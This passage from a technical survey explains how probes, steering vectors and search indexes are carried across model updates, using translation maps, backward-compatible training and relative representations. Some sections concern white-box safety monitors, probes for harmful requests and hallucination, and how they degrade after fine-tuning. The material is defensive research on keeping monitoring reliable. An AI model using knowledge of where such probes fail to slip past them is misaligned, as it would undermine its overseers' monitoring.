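‖O − RN‖² = ‖O‖² + ‖N‖² − 2 tr(RᵀONᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, and the task is to make that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes ONᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (they rotate or reflect) and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ZΣ) with Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is orthogonal as well, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity. That gives

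R = UVᵀ.

In the example, ONᵀ has rows (0, 16) and (−4, 0), and its singular values are 16 and 4. Replacing both with 1 gives rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the map found above.

A rotation has less freedom to fit noise than an unconstrained least-squares map. It also preserves every distance and angle among the new representations, but that also means it cannot undo a stretch. If version 2 had multiplied the second coordinate by 3, Procrustes would return the identity, while least squares would divide that coordinate by 3.

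Each cloud of points also has its own centre, so one normally subtracts the means, μ_old and μ_new, before fitting the rotation R. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) shows how to carry a classifier across in that case. The weights become Rᵀw and the offset becomes b + w·μ_old − (Rᵀw)·μ_new. Carrying over only the weights shifts every score by the same constant and makes the threshold wrong.

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) compares Procrustes with two other maps. A *low-rank affine* map compresses the new vector to, say, 64 numbers and then expands it. For 768 dimensions this takes about 99,000 parameters, against 590,000 for a full matrix. However, the output can vary along only 64 directions, so the map loses whatever the old representation stored in the others. A *small neural network* computes n + W₂σ(W₁n + b₁) + b₂, the new vector n plus a learned correction. It can fit nonlinear changes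 that no matrix can, but it needs a training run (about a minute on one GPU in this paper) and, unlike the other two maps, can't be folded into a linear probe.

### What the team must have kept

Fitting any of the four maps requires pairs of old and new outputs, so someone must be able to run the old model or must have stored its outputs. A search index already contains the old embedding of every document, so its owner only has to run a sample of documents through the new model. Vejendla used 20,000 of a million, and 5,000 did nearly as well. Nobody stores a language model's internal activations by default, so a team that wants to use stored activations has to record them before the update. This takes little storage, since 10,000 vectors of 3,584 numbers at two bytes each come to about 72 megabytes per layer.

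The inputs used to fit the map must also resemble those the readout will be used on. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted ridge maps between three separately trained models on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. On other Wikipedia text, the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's representations. On customer reviews and answers to trick questions, the texts their probes were meant for, the maps explained only 13% to 47%.

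Vejendla found a similar weakness. The queries that the map handled badly often involved rare names or fell between two topics. He also built an artificial case in which half of the document classes had shifted in a simple way and the other half in a complicated one. A single map recovered 85% of the new model's retrieval performance, while using a separate map for each half recovered 94%.

A team can check the repaired probe without labels by holding back some inputs of the kind the probe is for, then comparing its scores on them with the scores the old probe gave on the old model. A close match covers only the kinds of input in the sample, so the map can still fail on others.

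### Repairing probes after fine-tuning

Duan tested the repair on 216 combinations of model, update, property, layer and training subsample. He fitted one map for each model, update and layer, on prompts he did not use for testing. The probe had degraded enough to need repair in 111 of the 216 combinations, and the map repaired it in all 111.

Duan's definition of "repaired" is lenient. A probe must regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90. The actual recoveries were much better. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and with the best map they reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The probes for harmful requests reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951.

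An arbitrary map would probably not have worked, because two controls both made the stale probes worse. In one, Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. In the other, he shuffled the pairs before fitting, matching the old representation of one prompt with the new representation of another.

Duan had also prepared more demanding repairs in case a map failed: recalibrating the scores, training on a few labels, and fully retraining the probe. He never needed them, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would add. It covers two models and small LoRA updates. Nobody seems to have run the same test after a heavier update, such as DeepSeek's distillation, although Tsatsos's results suggest that harm probes may not need the repair there.

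### Search indexes and the 95–99% figure

A company that changes the embedding model behind a search index normally has to run every stored document through the new model. With a map, it could encode only the incoming queries with the new model, translate them into the old representation, and search the existing index. Vejendla estimates that for a million documents this replaces about 100 GPU-hours of work with half an hour, and the translation adds less than 10 microseconds to a query.

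He tested three text collections and one image collection. For the text, he replaced the small embedding model MiniLM with the larger MPNet. He measured what share of the new model's ten nearest documents the translated query also found.

| Map | Text (three collections) | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% to 72% | 64% |
| Procrustes | 95% to 97% | 94% |
| Low-rank affine | 97% to 98% | 96% |
| Small neural network | 98% to 99% | 98% |

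When the old embeddings came from GloVe, a much older method that averages fixed word vectors, the best map recovered only 72%.

The row without a map, where queries found two thirds of the right documents, is hard to believe. MiniLM and MPNet embeddings have different coordinate systems and different lengths (384 and 768 numbers), so an untranslated query should find almost none of the right documents among a million. Something about the set-up probably made the task easier than a real migration.

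In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to judging a map by how closely it approaches the new model's recall. A company deciding whether to use a map already has a working system, the old model with the old index, so the map is only worth using if it beats that system. If the old model's recall is M_old and the new model's is M_new, the map must recover more than M_old / M_new of the new model's recall.

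In the main example, a company replaces MiniLM with bge-base on a collection of a million passages. Recall, the share of passages judged relevant by people that appear in the top ten results, is 0.8335 with the old model and 0.8805 with the new one. To match the old model, a map must therefore keep 0.8335 / 0.8805 = 94.7% of the new model's recall. Procrustes kept 46.8%, a recall of 0.41, and the best of five families of map kept 64%, a recall of about 0.56. With either map, search would find far fewer of the relevant passages than it did before the upgrade.

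The smaller the improvement from the old model to the new one, the closer the bar is to 100%. Over the twelve real upgrades in the main study, it lay between 91.9% and 99.2%, so a map that recovers 95% can easily be worse than keeping the old model. Zhao and colleagues tried all five families of maps on fifteen pairs of models. Maps beat the old model for only one pair, two sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model, and by at most 0.0044, about a ninth of the gain from the full upgrade.

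Bad maps don't seem to explain every loss. On one pair, two embedding models for computer code, their Procrustes map recovered 98%, which is in Vejendla's range. But the old model already performed at 99.9% of the new one's level, so the map still did worse than the old model.

They also point out that a map only postpones re-encoding, since the company must still re-encode every document if it ever wants to retire the old index. In the meantime it can keep serving the old model, whose recall in the example is 0.047 lower than the new model's. Or it can use the old index to retrieve 50 candidates per query, encode those with the new model and re-rank them. This came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after encoding about a quarter of the collection, but encoding 50 passages added a noticeable delay of 31 to 187 milliseconds to each query.

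### Maps that keep more of the new model

All five families were trained to reproduce the old embeddings, which may be part of the problem. If the old model placed a query badly, a perfect map will reproduce the error. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (Byun, 2026) adds loss terms that reward the map for keeping the structure of the new embeddings. A second network should be able to reconstruct the new embedding from the translated one, and the translation should preserve distances between pairs of inputs and angles within triples.

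Byun measures success against the old model, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. In one upgrade, from the image-and-text model CLIP to the much larger UniME, the old model averaged 40.3 on 36 tasks and the new one averaged 63.7. The plain squared-distance map scored 20.0, about half the old model's score. With the extra terms, the map scored 49.6, a gain over the old model of about 40% of what a full re-encoding would bring. The other upgrades in the study also scored higher than the old model on average.

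So a map can outperform the old model, though CLIP was easy to beat because it had only 63% of UniME's score. Upgrading from E5-V to UniME was a harder test, because E5-V already had 94% of UniME's score at finding images from text. Byun's map reached 98%. It would be useful to test the same method on the text collections of Zhao and colleagues, where plain maps did badly.

Some owners only need the map to match the old system's performance. This is much easier than improving on it, and it is also the standard for most probes. At LinkedIn, many ranking models use the same embeddings of members and jobs, and each new version of the embeddings used to force all of these models to retrain, which could take months. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, describe fitting a linear map from each new version to the previous one,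 so that the ranking models can keep using the representation they were trained on. They report no loss in offline or live tests, but give no figures. Errors could accumulate when such maps are chained over many versions, which Vejendla lists as an open question.

An alternative to fitting a map is to keep the old model running beside the new one just to feed the probe. That would work for a property of the request, such as whether it is harmful, since both models receive the same request. But it requires running a second model on every request, so a map that adds no computation at run time can be worth having even if it loses a little accuracy. Keeping the old model wouldn't work for a probe meant to detect something about the new model's own state, such as whether the new model is about to give a wrong answer.

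### Why a light fine-tune is easier than a new model

The two sets of results are consistent because the models are related in different ways. After a LoRA fine-tune, the new vector is mostly the old vector plus a modest change, and a linear map can undo much of that change. Two models trained separately may represent much of the same information, but a matrix that turns one representation into the other may not exist. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the best rotation left an error 96% as large as the old embeddings.

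How accurate the map must be also depends on the readout. For a linear probe, the map has to be right only along the probe's direction. For search, errors in every direction matter, because the mapped query has to be closer to the right document than to any of a million others.

This would explain why probes still work, though less well, when transferred between unrelated models. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a 9-billion Qwen and a 12-billion Gemma. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target's above-chance AUC, so where the target's own probe scores 0.97, the transferred one would score about 0.88 to 0.93. But they kept only 65% to 79% of the separation between the classes, as measured by d′. If the scores are normally distributed, recall at a 1% false-positive rate in the same example would drop from about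 63% to between 27% and 41%.

Other properties transfer less well. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) moved a probe for hallucination (confident false answers) across 42 pairs of models in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. A linear map between layers at matching depths gave an AUC of about 0.60. Their map, which combines several layers of one model to reconstruct each layer of the other, reached 0.66 to 0.69. That is below the 0.70 at which Duan counts a probe as unusable. They fitted each map on about a thousand prompts, less than a tenth as many as Sadeghi and Becker used, which may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that hallucination depends on what a particular model knows. Sadeghi and Becker found that their three models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer.

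### Moving steering vectors

The same technique can carry over interventions that change a model's behaviour. A *steering vector* is a direction added to a model's representation while it runs, for example to make its answers more positive. People often compute this vector by subtracting the average representation of negative texts from the average for positive ones. Because the vector acts inside the new model, it needs a map in the opposite direction, from old to new. The map's offset cancels because a steering vector is a difference between two points.

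According to Sudakov and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues fitted a map between one layer of each model and judged it by its effect on the receiving model's behaviour. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could steer the 8-billion version, in most cases with similar effects. That study fitted its map using the vectors each model stores for the words in its vocabulary, so it needed no input texts. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that make a model answer in another language and moved them between two sizes of Gemma 2. They worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages but did almost nothing for others.

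Sadeghi and Becker compared steering and probing on the same models. The steering vectors they carried over had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. In 11 of 12 cases, the vector's share was smaller than the corresponding probe's. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set beforehand, so this is a tendency at most. Even so, a team can't take a successfully repaired probe as evidence that a steering vector for the same concept will still work.

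## Training the new model to stay compatible with the old one

A translation map is fitted after training, when the new representation may already have lost information the old readouts need. The alternative is to train the new model to stay *backward-compatible* while it learns its task, meaning that readouts and stored data made for the old representation work directly with the new one. This keeps old readouts accurate through several updates but usually lowers the new model's quality somewhat.

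The idea comes from image search. In a face-search service, the stored photos form the *gallery*, and the photo a user submits is the *query*. Engineers call re-encoding the whole gallery for a new model *backfilling*. *Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) reports that this takes weeks or even months in large systems. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, add that backfilling can be impossible, because privacy rules may have forced the service to delete the photos and keep only the embeddings.

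### What counts as compatible

The formal definition comes from Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*. Write old(a) and new(a) for the two models' embeddings of photo a, and d for the distance between embeddings. The new model is compatible if, for every pair of photos a and b,

d(new(a), old(b)) ≤ d(old(a), old(b)) when a and b show the same person, and

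d(new(a), old(b)) ≥ d(old(a), old(b)) when they show different people.

Replacing the old query embedding with the new one must never move a query away from photos of the same person or towards photos of anyone else.

Nobody can check this for a large gallery, since a million photos form about 500 billion pairs. Shen and colleagues therefore use a weaker test in practice. Let M(q, g) be the search accuracy when model q encodes the queries and model g has encoded the gallery. The new model passes if

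M(new, old) > M(old, old),

that is, if new queries on the old gallery do better than old queries did. An unchanged model satisfies the formal definition but fails this test, because it can't beat itself.

The formal definition is also stricter than search requires, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning*. Suppose the old model puts a query at distance 0.6 from a photo of the right person and 0.5 from a photo of a stranger, so the search returns the stranger. The new model puts the same query at 0.7 from the right person and 0.9 from the stranger. The search now returns the right person, but the distance to that person's photo has grown, which violates the definition. Zhou and colleagues require only that each new query be closer to old embeddings of its own class than to those of any other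 class.

The practical test is a slightly stricter form of same-accuracy validity, because the new model has to improve on the old one.

### Keeping the old classifier in the training loss

Shen and colleagues also proposed the first method for meeting the test, *backward-compatible training*. The old model learned its embeddings by classifying photos of known people. On top of the network sat a classifier with one weight vector per person, and training pushed each embedding towards the vector of the right person. The service doesn't need this classifier for search, but the method reuses it:

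1. Build the new network, with a new classifier of its own, and train both on the new and usually larger dataset.
2. Pass the new network's embeddings through the old classifier as well, with its weights frozen.
3. Minimise the sum of the two classification losses, L(new classifier, new network) + λ L(old classifier, new network), where λ sets the weight of the second.
4. After training, discard both classifiers and use the new network for queries.

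This works because the old classifier's vector for a person points to where that person's old embeddings cluster. If the second loss is low, the new embeddings are there too, close to the ones in the gallery. The old classifier has no vector for people who were not in its training data, so Shen and colleagues tried using the average of the old model's embeddings of each person instead.

The old model was trained on photos of half the people in a set of 1.7 million celebrity photos, and the new model was trained on the whole set. Both were then tested on other people's faces, with the match threshold set so that 1% of searches for people outside the gallery returned a false match.

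| Model for the queries | Model for the gallery | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, with a penalty on its distance from the old embeddings | Old | 0.5% |
| New, with the old classifier in the loss | Old | 67.2% |
| The same, with averaged vectors for new people | Old | 70.7% |
| The same, with averaged vectors for new people | Itself | 74.4% |
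| New, trained independently | Itself | 76.9% |

Without re-encoding a single photo, the best version achieved 65% of the improvement that a full upgrade would have brought.

It is surprising that the distance penalty failed, since pulling each new embedding towards the old one looks like the obvious method. Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty is too local and restrictive. That can't be true in every case, because *Darwinian Model Upgrades* reports that a similar penalty, on the angle between old and new embeddings, passed the test in a search for landmarks.

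Backward-compatible training sometimes fails or helps only a little. When the new model ended in a step that sets negative coordinates to zero, accuracy on the old gallery fell to 17.7%. When the two models used very different classification losses, accuracy was 45.5%, below the old model's 54.2%. In a search for pedestrians across cameras, the method passed the compatibility test but achieved only 12% of the possible improvement.

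Shen and colleagues also trained three successive versions of a model on a quarter, half and all of the data, training each new version to be compatible only with the one before. Accuracy on the first version's gallery rose from 22.6% with the first version's queries to 39.0% with the second's, then fell to 36.1% with the third's, even though the third model was much better than the second.

The old classifier is a frozen readout, so a team could in principle protect a safety probe in the same way, by adding the probe's error on labelled requests to the fine-tuning loss. This would protect that one probe on requests like the labelled ones. It would not protect readouts the team doesn't know about.

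### Class positions that never move

In ordinary training, the classifier's vectors move with every update. When new classes are added, the vectors for the old ones shift to make room. A *simplex classifier* prevents this by fixing all the vectors before the first training run.

A simplex is a set of points that are all equally far from each other, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle or a tetrahedron. A simplex with K corners fits in K − 1 dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between any two corners, measured from the centre, is −1/(K − 1). The developer assigns each class a fixed corner and trains the network to map images of that class towards it. Every later version of the network uses the same corners.

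The developer also has to create more corners than there are classes, to reserve places for later classes. During training, the reserved corners count as wrong answers, which keeps existing classes away from them. If the vectors could move, those of classes without images would drift together and the reserved space would disappear.

Biondi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two versions trained this way satisfy both of Shen's inequalities on average. Both versions must use the same simplex, with more corners than classes. Each class's embeddings must fill a round cap on the sphere, centred on the class's corner, and the cap must shrink from one version to the next. The network must also be flexible enough for each class to reach its corner independently of the others.

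They estimate the average distances by random sampling, but with cosine distance (one minus the cosine) a short calculation gives the same result. Let m_old be the average cosine between a class's old embeddings and its corner, and m_new the same for the new ones. Because the caps are round, the average embedding of a class is its corner multiplied by m. For two images picked independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages. The average distance between a new query and an old gallery image is therefore

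1 − m_old m_new for the same class, and

1 + m_old m_new / (K − 1) for different classes.

With old queries, m_old replaces m_new. If the caps shrink, m_new is larger than m_old, so the first distance falls and the second rises, as the definition requires.

The two inequalities hold by very different margins. With 100 corners, m_old = 0.8 and m_new = 0.9, the same-class distance falls from 0.36 to 0.28, while the different-class distance rises only from 1.0065 to 1.0073, so almost all of the improvement comes from tighter classes. *Stationary Representations*, an earlier paper from the same group (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2024), modelled the classes as balls and used straight-line distance. Only the same-class inequality held in that model, because shrinking a ball also brings its points closer, on average, to the points of other classes.

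The conditions can fail in practice. When developers fine-tune a network on new classes, it may partly forget the old ones, and their caps then grow. A search also depends on individual distances rather than averages, and the classes in a search test usually have no corner, because they were absent from training. So the theorem makes success plausible, but experiments are needed to tell whether the method works.

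Biondi and colleagues fine-tuned a model through 31 versions on each of three image collections, adding a few classes at a time. For all 465 pairs of versions, they checked whether the later version's queries passed the practical test on the earlier version's gallery. Their method passed in 49%, 77% and 60% of pairs on the three collections, compared with 1%, under 1% and 8% for backward-compatible training adapted to the same setting. Nearly every method passed after a single update, so tests with only one update are weak evidence of how a method performs over longer sequences.

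However, the fixed corners alone don't explain these results. The method also uses a *contrastive loss*, which pulls each image's new embedding towards its previous embedding and pushes the new embeddings of other images away from it. In a run with 16 versions, Biondi and colleagues tried each loss separately. With only the simplex loss, none of the 120 pairs passed. With only the contrastive loss, 96% passed, but average accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 47.6% with both losses. In fine-tuning, then, compatibility seems to come mostly from the contrastive loss.

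The simplex's corners matter more when developers replace the model with a separately trained one, because the two models share those corners but no weights. In a sequence of 31 versions with two such replacements, the full method still passed in 65% of pairs. An older simplex method passed in 21%, and no method without a simplex passed in more than 1%.

The simplex also has drawbacks. In a test on faces, a simplex with 22,000 corners required embeddings of 21,999 numbers, against 768 for the other methods, so the gallery takes about 29 times as much storage. All corners are equally far apart, so the target positions put wolves no closer to dogs than to trucks. A reserved corner makes room for a new class but doesn't handle a concept change. If an old class turns out to be two, at least one of them must be moved from the corner where the stored embeddings are.

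### When the readouts are unknown

Hu and colleagues designed *BC-Aligner* for companies where many teams build on one shared embedding model. It preserves compatibility for the whole embedding rather than for any particular readout.

Call the versions M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. Along with each new version M_k, the team trains a matrix B_k that turns its embeddings into approximations of the previous version's. The basic loss is

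L(M_k) + λ × average of ‖B_k M_k(x) − M_{k−1}(x)‖²,

where L measures performance on the team's own task. After training, the team can delete M_{k−1}. If a fraud detector needs embeddings from version 0, the system takes the newest embedding and applies B_k, then B_{k−1}, and so on down to B₁.

B_k can influence the network during training, which a map fitted afterward cannot do, so the old embedding stays recoverable from the new one by a matrix. The new embedding can still use different axes, which a direct penalty on its distance from the old one would discourage. Hu and colleagues argue that recommendation systems need this freedom because users' tastes and products' popularity change.

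They tested the method on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and groceries. For each dataset, they trained five versions of the model on the earliest 50% to 90% of the reviews, and the network also grew across versions. The main task was to predict which products a user would review next. Five small neural networks, trained once on version 0's embeddings, stood in for other teams' systems. They predicted, for example, whether a product's average rating would be above a threshold. The table gives the average loss relative to keeping every version running, as a range across the three datasets.

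| How the team makes new versions | Loss on the main task | Loss in the old readouts' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using version 0 | 26–28% | 0% |
| Fine-tunes the previous version | 8–25% | 6–7% |
| Trains independently, no map | 0% | 22–31% |
| Trains independently, fits a matrix afterwards | 0% | 6–10% |
| Penalises distance to the previous embeddings | 9–11% | 0.3–0.8% |
| Trains with BC-Aligner | 3.0–3.4% | 0.1–0.7% |

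Guessing scores an AUC of 0.5, and the readouts started at an average of 0.66 to 0.73, so a loss of 22% to 31% leaves them close to guessing. BC-Aligner kept nearly all of the readouts' accuracy but lowered main-task performance by about 3%. On the instruments data, the losses of all five readouts stayed fairly stable through the four updates.

The parameter λ controls this tradeoff. When Hu and colleagues varied it from 1 to 32, higher values preserved more of the old readouts' performance at the expense of a larger drop on the main task.

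Biondi and colleagues objected in 2024 that chains of maps require more computation with every version. This applies when a service uses maps to bring its stored embeddings forward, because it must process the whole gallery again at each update. BC-Aligner's maps are linear and run from newer versions to older ones, so the team can multiply them into a single matrix in advance. Using the chain then takes no more computation as versions are added, although its error can still grow.

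### How errors grow along a chain of maps

Suppose each map makes an error of length at most ε, and no map can lengthen a vector by more than a factor L. Start with an embedding from version k and translate it back to version 0. The first map produces the embedding of version k − 1 plus an error of at most ε. The remaining k − 1 maps then act on this error too, and can stretch it to L^(k−1) ε. The second map adds a fresh error, which k − 2 maps can stretch, and so on until the last map, whose error nothing stretches. The total error is therefore at most

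ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

If embeddings have length 1 and each map is off by at most 0.02, the bounds are as follows.

| Updates | L = 1 | L = 1.1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 3.73 |

A rotation has L = 1, so errors from successive updates add up without being amplified. A matrix fitted by least squares may be more accurate at each step, but it can stretch some directions. If it stretches them by 10% at each update, the error after twenty updates can be longer than the embedding itself.

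These worst cases assume that every error points in the most damaging direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, and nothing stretches them, their typical size grows only with the square root of the number of updates. Ten updates then give about 0.06 (0.02 × √10) instead of 0.20. Hu and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why they measured slow growth. But if every new version handles the same rare products badly, the errors for those products could keep pointing the same way, and an average over all products would not show this.

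As with a single map, a probe can still work when the total error is large enough to make a search fail. But a team that doesn't know which readouts are in use can't rely on this, because a readout might depend on any direction.

BC-Aligner also limits the stretching directly. The earlier maps already exist when version k is trained, so the full loss can use them to calculate how a new error would appear in each earlier version, and it penalises the average. This steers the new model away from errors in directions that the old maps stretch. Compared with penalising only the single-step error, the full loss lowered the average distance from the true version 0 embeddings from 0.48 to 0.38 for instruments, from 0.40 to 0.28 for games and from 0.52 to 0.13 for groceries. The same loss gave worse results for maps fitted after training, raising the distance for groceries from 1.30 to 4.84. The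 benefit seems to depend on letting the network adapt along with the map.

### What compatibility costs the new model

Training a better model to stay compatible with a worse one tends to lower the better model's quality. In the face-search experiment, the compatible model reached 74.4% on a gallery it had encoded itself, while the independent one reached 76.9%. The loss remains even after a service has replaced every old embedding, because the constraint has shaped the network.

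Zhou and colleagues illustrate the cause with two landmarks whose photos the old model could hardly tell apart, so their old embeddings form one cluster. If training pulls the new embeddings of each landmark towards the centre of its old ones, the new model will also confuse the two, even if its data and architecture would have allowed it to separate them.

The loss in performance varies a lot. In Shen's pedestrian search experiment, the compatible model scored 60.1 and the independent one 60.3, on a scale from 0 to 100. In some tests the compatible model did slightly better, perhaps because the old model acted as a useful constraint. Three newer methods try to relax the compatibility requirement where the old representation is poor.

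*Darwinian Model Upgrades* reduces the weight of the compatibility loss for images that the old classifier was unsure about. It also trains a small network to move the stored embeddings towards the new representation. Moving a billion embeddings would take less than eight hours on one GPU. The main test searched for landmarks in 762,000 photos and was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right photos are nearer the top of the results. The old model scored 18.93 on its own gallery.

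| Training of the new model | New queries, new gallery | Cost | New queries, old gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25.58 | – | – |
| Backward-compatible training | 24.55 | 4.0% | 21.12 |
| With selective weights | 24.75 | 3.2% | 21.60 |
| With selective weights and upgraded gallery | 25.00 | 2.3% | 22.56 |

The gain from the weights alone is 0.2 points on 750 queries, which could be chance. A large effect is also unlikely because the formula gives each image in a batch a weight proportional to 1 − p, where the values of p are higher for uncertain images and add up to 1 over the batch. The total reduction equals the weight of one image, and each GPU's batch has 256. The upgraded gallery is the more convincing part of the method, at least for old data, though it changes the stored embeddings.

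In prototype perturbation, Zhou and colleagues compute the centre of each class's old embeddings and push it away from the nearest other centres, then train the new model to match the shifted centre. For a centre p, they average the differences p − p′ over its neighbours p′, giving closer neighbours more weight, and multiply the result by a constant to get the push. They repeat the calculation during training, using the new model's centres too. Small pushes worked best, with a constant of 0.01.

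An old model was trained on 9% of the landmark classes and a new one on 30%, and the new model was tested on galleries it had encoded itself.

| Training of the new model | Oxford buildings | Paris buildings | Large landmark set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 55.8 | 75.1 | 12.1 |
| Backward-compatible training | 51.2 | 71.5 | 10.4 |
| Zhou's method without the push | 55.0 | 75.4 | 11.8 |
| Zhou's method with the push | 58.0 | 76.2 | 12.7 |

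With the push, the compatible model outperformed the independent one on all three sets, and its queries did better on the old gallery than those from backward-compatible training. But much of the improvement appears in the third row, before any push, and comes from a different compatibility loss, which compares each new embedding with the centres of all the old classes. The Oxford set has only 70 queries, so its scores are noisy.

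Perturbation can remove the drop in score in some upgrades, but the drop returned in harder conditions. When the new model had a larger network, it scored 63.0 on the Oxford set, compared with 63.6 for independent training. When both models started from random weights instead of a pretrained network, the new model scored 46.5, compared with 49.5 for independent training.

**Hyperbolic embeddings.** *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (Bui, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses hyperbolic space to constrain the new model less where the old one was uncertain. In this space, volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The old model tends to give unfamiliar images shorter embeddings, which lie nearer the centre, so an embedding's length can measure confidence. Training pushes the new embedding to stay inside a cone that starts at the old one and opens outwards. The cone is wider when the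 old embedding is shorter. In the standard setting, it extends about 3 degrees to each side for an old embedding of length 2, measured before conversion to hyperbolic space, and about 23 degrees for a length of 0.5.

Bui and colleagues report that this improved compatibility over the best conventional method by 21.4% when they counted only the first search result, and by 44.8% when they used mean average precision. They also report no loss in the new model's own performance. Both percentages measure how well new queries work on old data, so they are not directly comparable with the reductions above.

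Selective inheritance and hyperbolic cones both use the old model's confidence to decide how much of its representation to keep, so an old embedding that is confidently wrong still gets a full weight or a narrow cone. *Darwinian Model Upgrades* also tried weights based on the probability that the old classifier gave to the correct label, which would catch such errors. That version reduced performance slightly more, by 2.7% instead of 2.3%, and it needs a correct label for every image.

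## Reading relations to reference examples instead of coordinates

Backward-compatible training requires control over the new model's training, and fitting a translation map requires the old model's outputs. Moschella and colleagues proposed a method that requires neither. They describe each input by its similarity to a fixed list of reference examples, and the readout uses these similarities instead of the coordinates. If an update rotates the whole space, the reference examples rotate with it, so the similarities stay the same. Probes built this way often work even on models from other developers, but they sometimes fail on a model that clearly encodes the information.

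### How the rotation cancels out

Choose k inputs as reference examples, and let a₁ to aₖ be their representations in whichever model is running. The *relative representation* of an input with representation x is the list

(cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ)).

Suppose an update rotates every representation by R and multiplies it by a positive number c. Rotations preserve lengths and dot products, so

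cos(cRx, cRa) = c²(Rx·Ra) / (c‖Rx‖ c‖Ra‖) = x·a / (‖x‖‖a‖) = cos(x, a).

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first number was high for dangerous requests and the second for requests about computers. Three more requests serve as reference examples here: A, "How do I stab someone?", at (1, −1); B, "How do I write ransomware?", at (1, 1); and C, "How do I order groceries online?", at (−1, 0). The 90-degree rotation moves them to (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). The cosines below are the same in both versions. The last column gives the score of a probe that adds the first two cosines and subtracts the third.

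| Request | Version 1 | Version 2 | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison a neighbour | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.89 | 2.16 |
| Crash life support | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0.32 | 0.95 | −0.89 | 2.16 |
| Kill a stuck program | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −0.95 | −0.32 | 0.89 | −2.16 |
| Bake bread | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −0.32 | −0.95 | 0.89 | −2.16 |

A little algebra shows where the old probe's weights have gone. If the probe gives weight vⱼ to the j-th cosine, its score is

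Σⱼ vⱼ cos(x, aⱼ) = (Σⱼ vⱼ aⱼ/‖aⱼ‖) · x/‖x‖.

This is an ordinary linear probe on x scaled to length 1, and its weights are a mixture of the reference examples' vectors. The weights are (2.41, 0) in version 1 and (0, 2.41) in version 2, where a fresh probe would find the same direction. The team stores only the v's and gets the reference vectors by running the new model on the reference examples.

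Cosines change when every point shifts by the same amount. If version 2 had instead added 3 to the first coordinate of every point, the four scores would be 0.92, 0.92, 0.66 and 0.66, and the old threshold of 0 would no longer work. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation steps in many networks to keep the points centred. Cosines also change when one coordinate is stretched, as in the earlier example of a coordinate multiplied by 3. The list also leaves out the length of x and any part of x at right angles to all the reference examples.

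Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on one network's relative representations, then used it unchanged on another network's. On a test that sorts questions by type, classifiers scored 88 out of 100 with their original language model and 76 with a different one. Classifiers that used ordinary coordinates scored 21 after the swap. A classifier for English product reviews scored 83 on Spanish reviews processed by a Spanish model, but 66 on Japanese ones. Translated reviews served as the matching reference examples. Scores dropped more when the task required finer distinctions. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, swapped classifiers scored 31 to 62, compared with 73 to 82 on their own networks.

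### One probe for models of different sizes

Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), applied the method to probes that monitor language models. These probes also have to work across models of different depths, and layer 20 of a 32-layer model may have no counterpart in an 80-layer one. Bakker and Louizos avoid choosing a layer by joining the vectors from all layers into one and measuring angles between the joined vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined vector has 131,072 numbers (32 layers of 4,096). With 300 reference examples, the probe's input is 300 angles, whatever the model's width or depth. Because they join the vectors without rescaling them, layers whose vectors have larger magnitudes affect the angles more.

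They tested probes for three kinds of property. On multiple-choice trivia, the probe reads the model just before it answers and predicts either the option the model will choose or the correct one. For safety, the probe predicts whether a separate classifier, Llama Guard, will label the model's reply unsafe. For mathematics, it uses the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be right. The table gives average AUCs, with the trivia results taken from the two-option versions of the tests.

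| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, own model | Reference-based probe, own model | Reference-based probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option (SciQ) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
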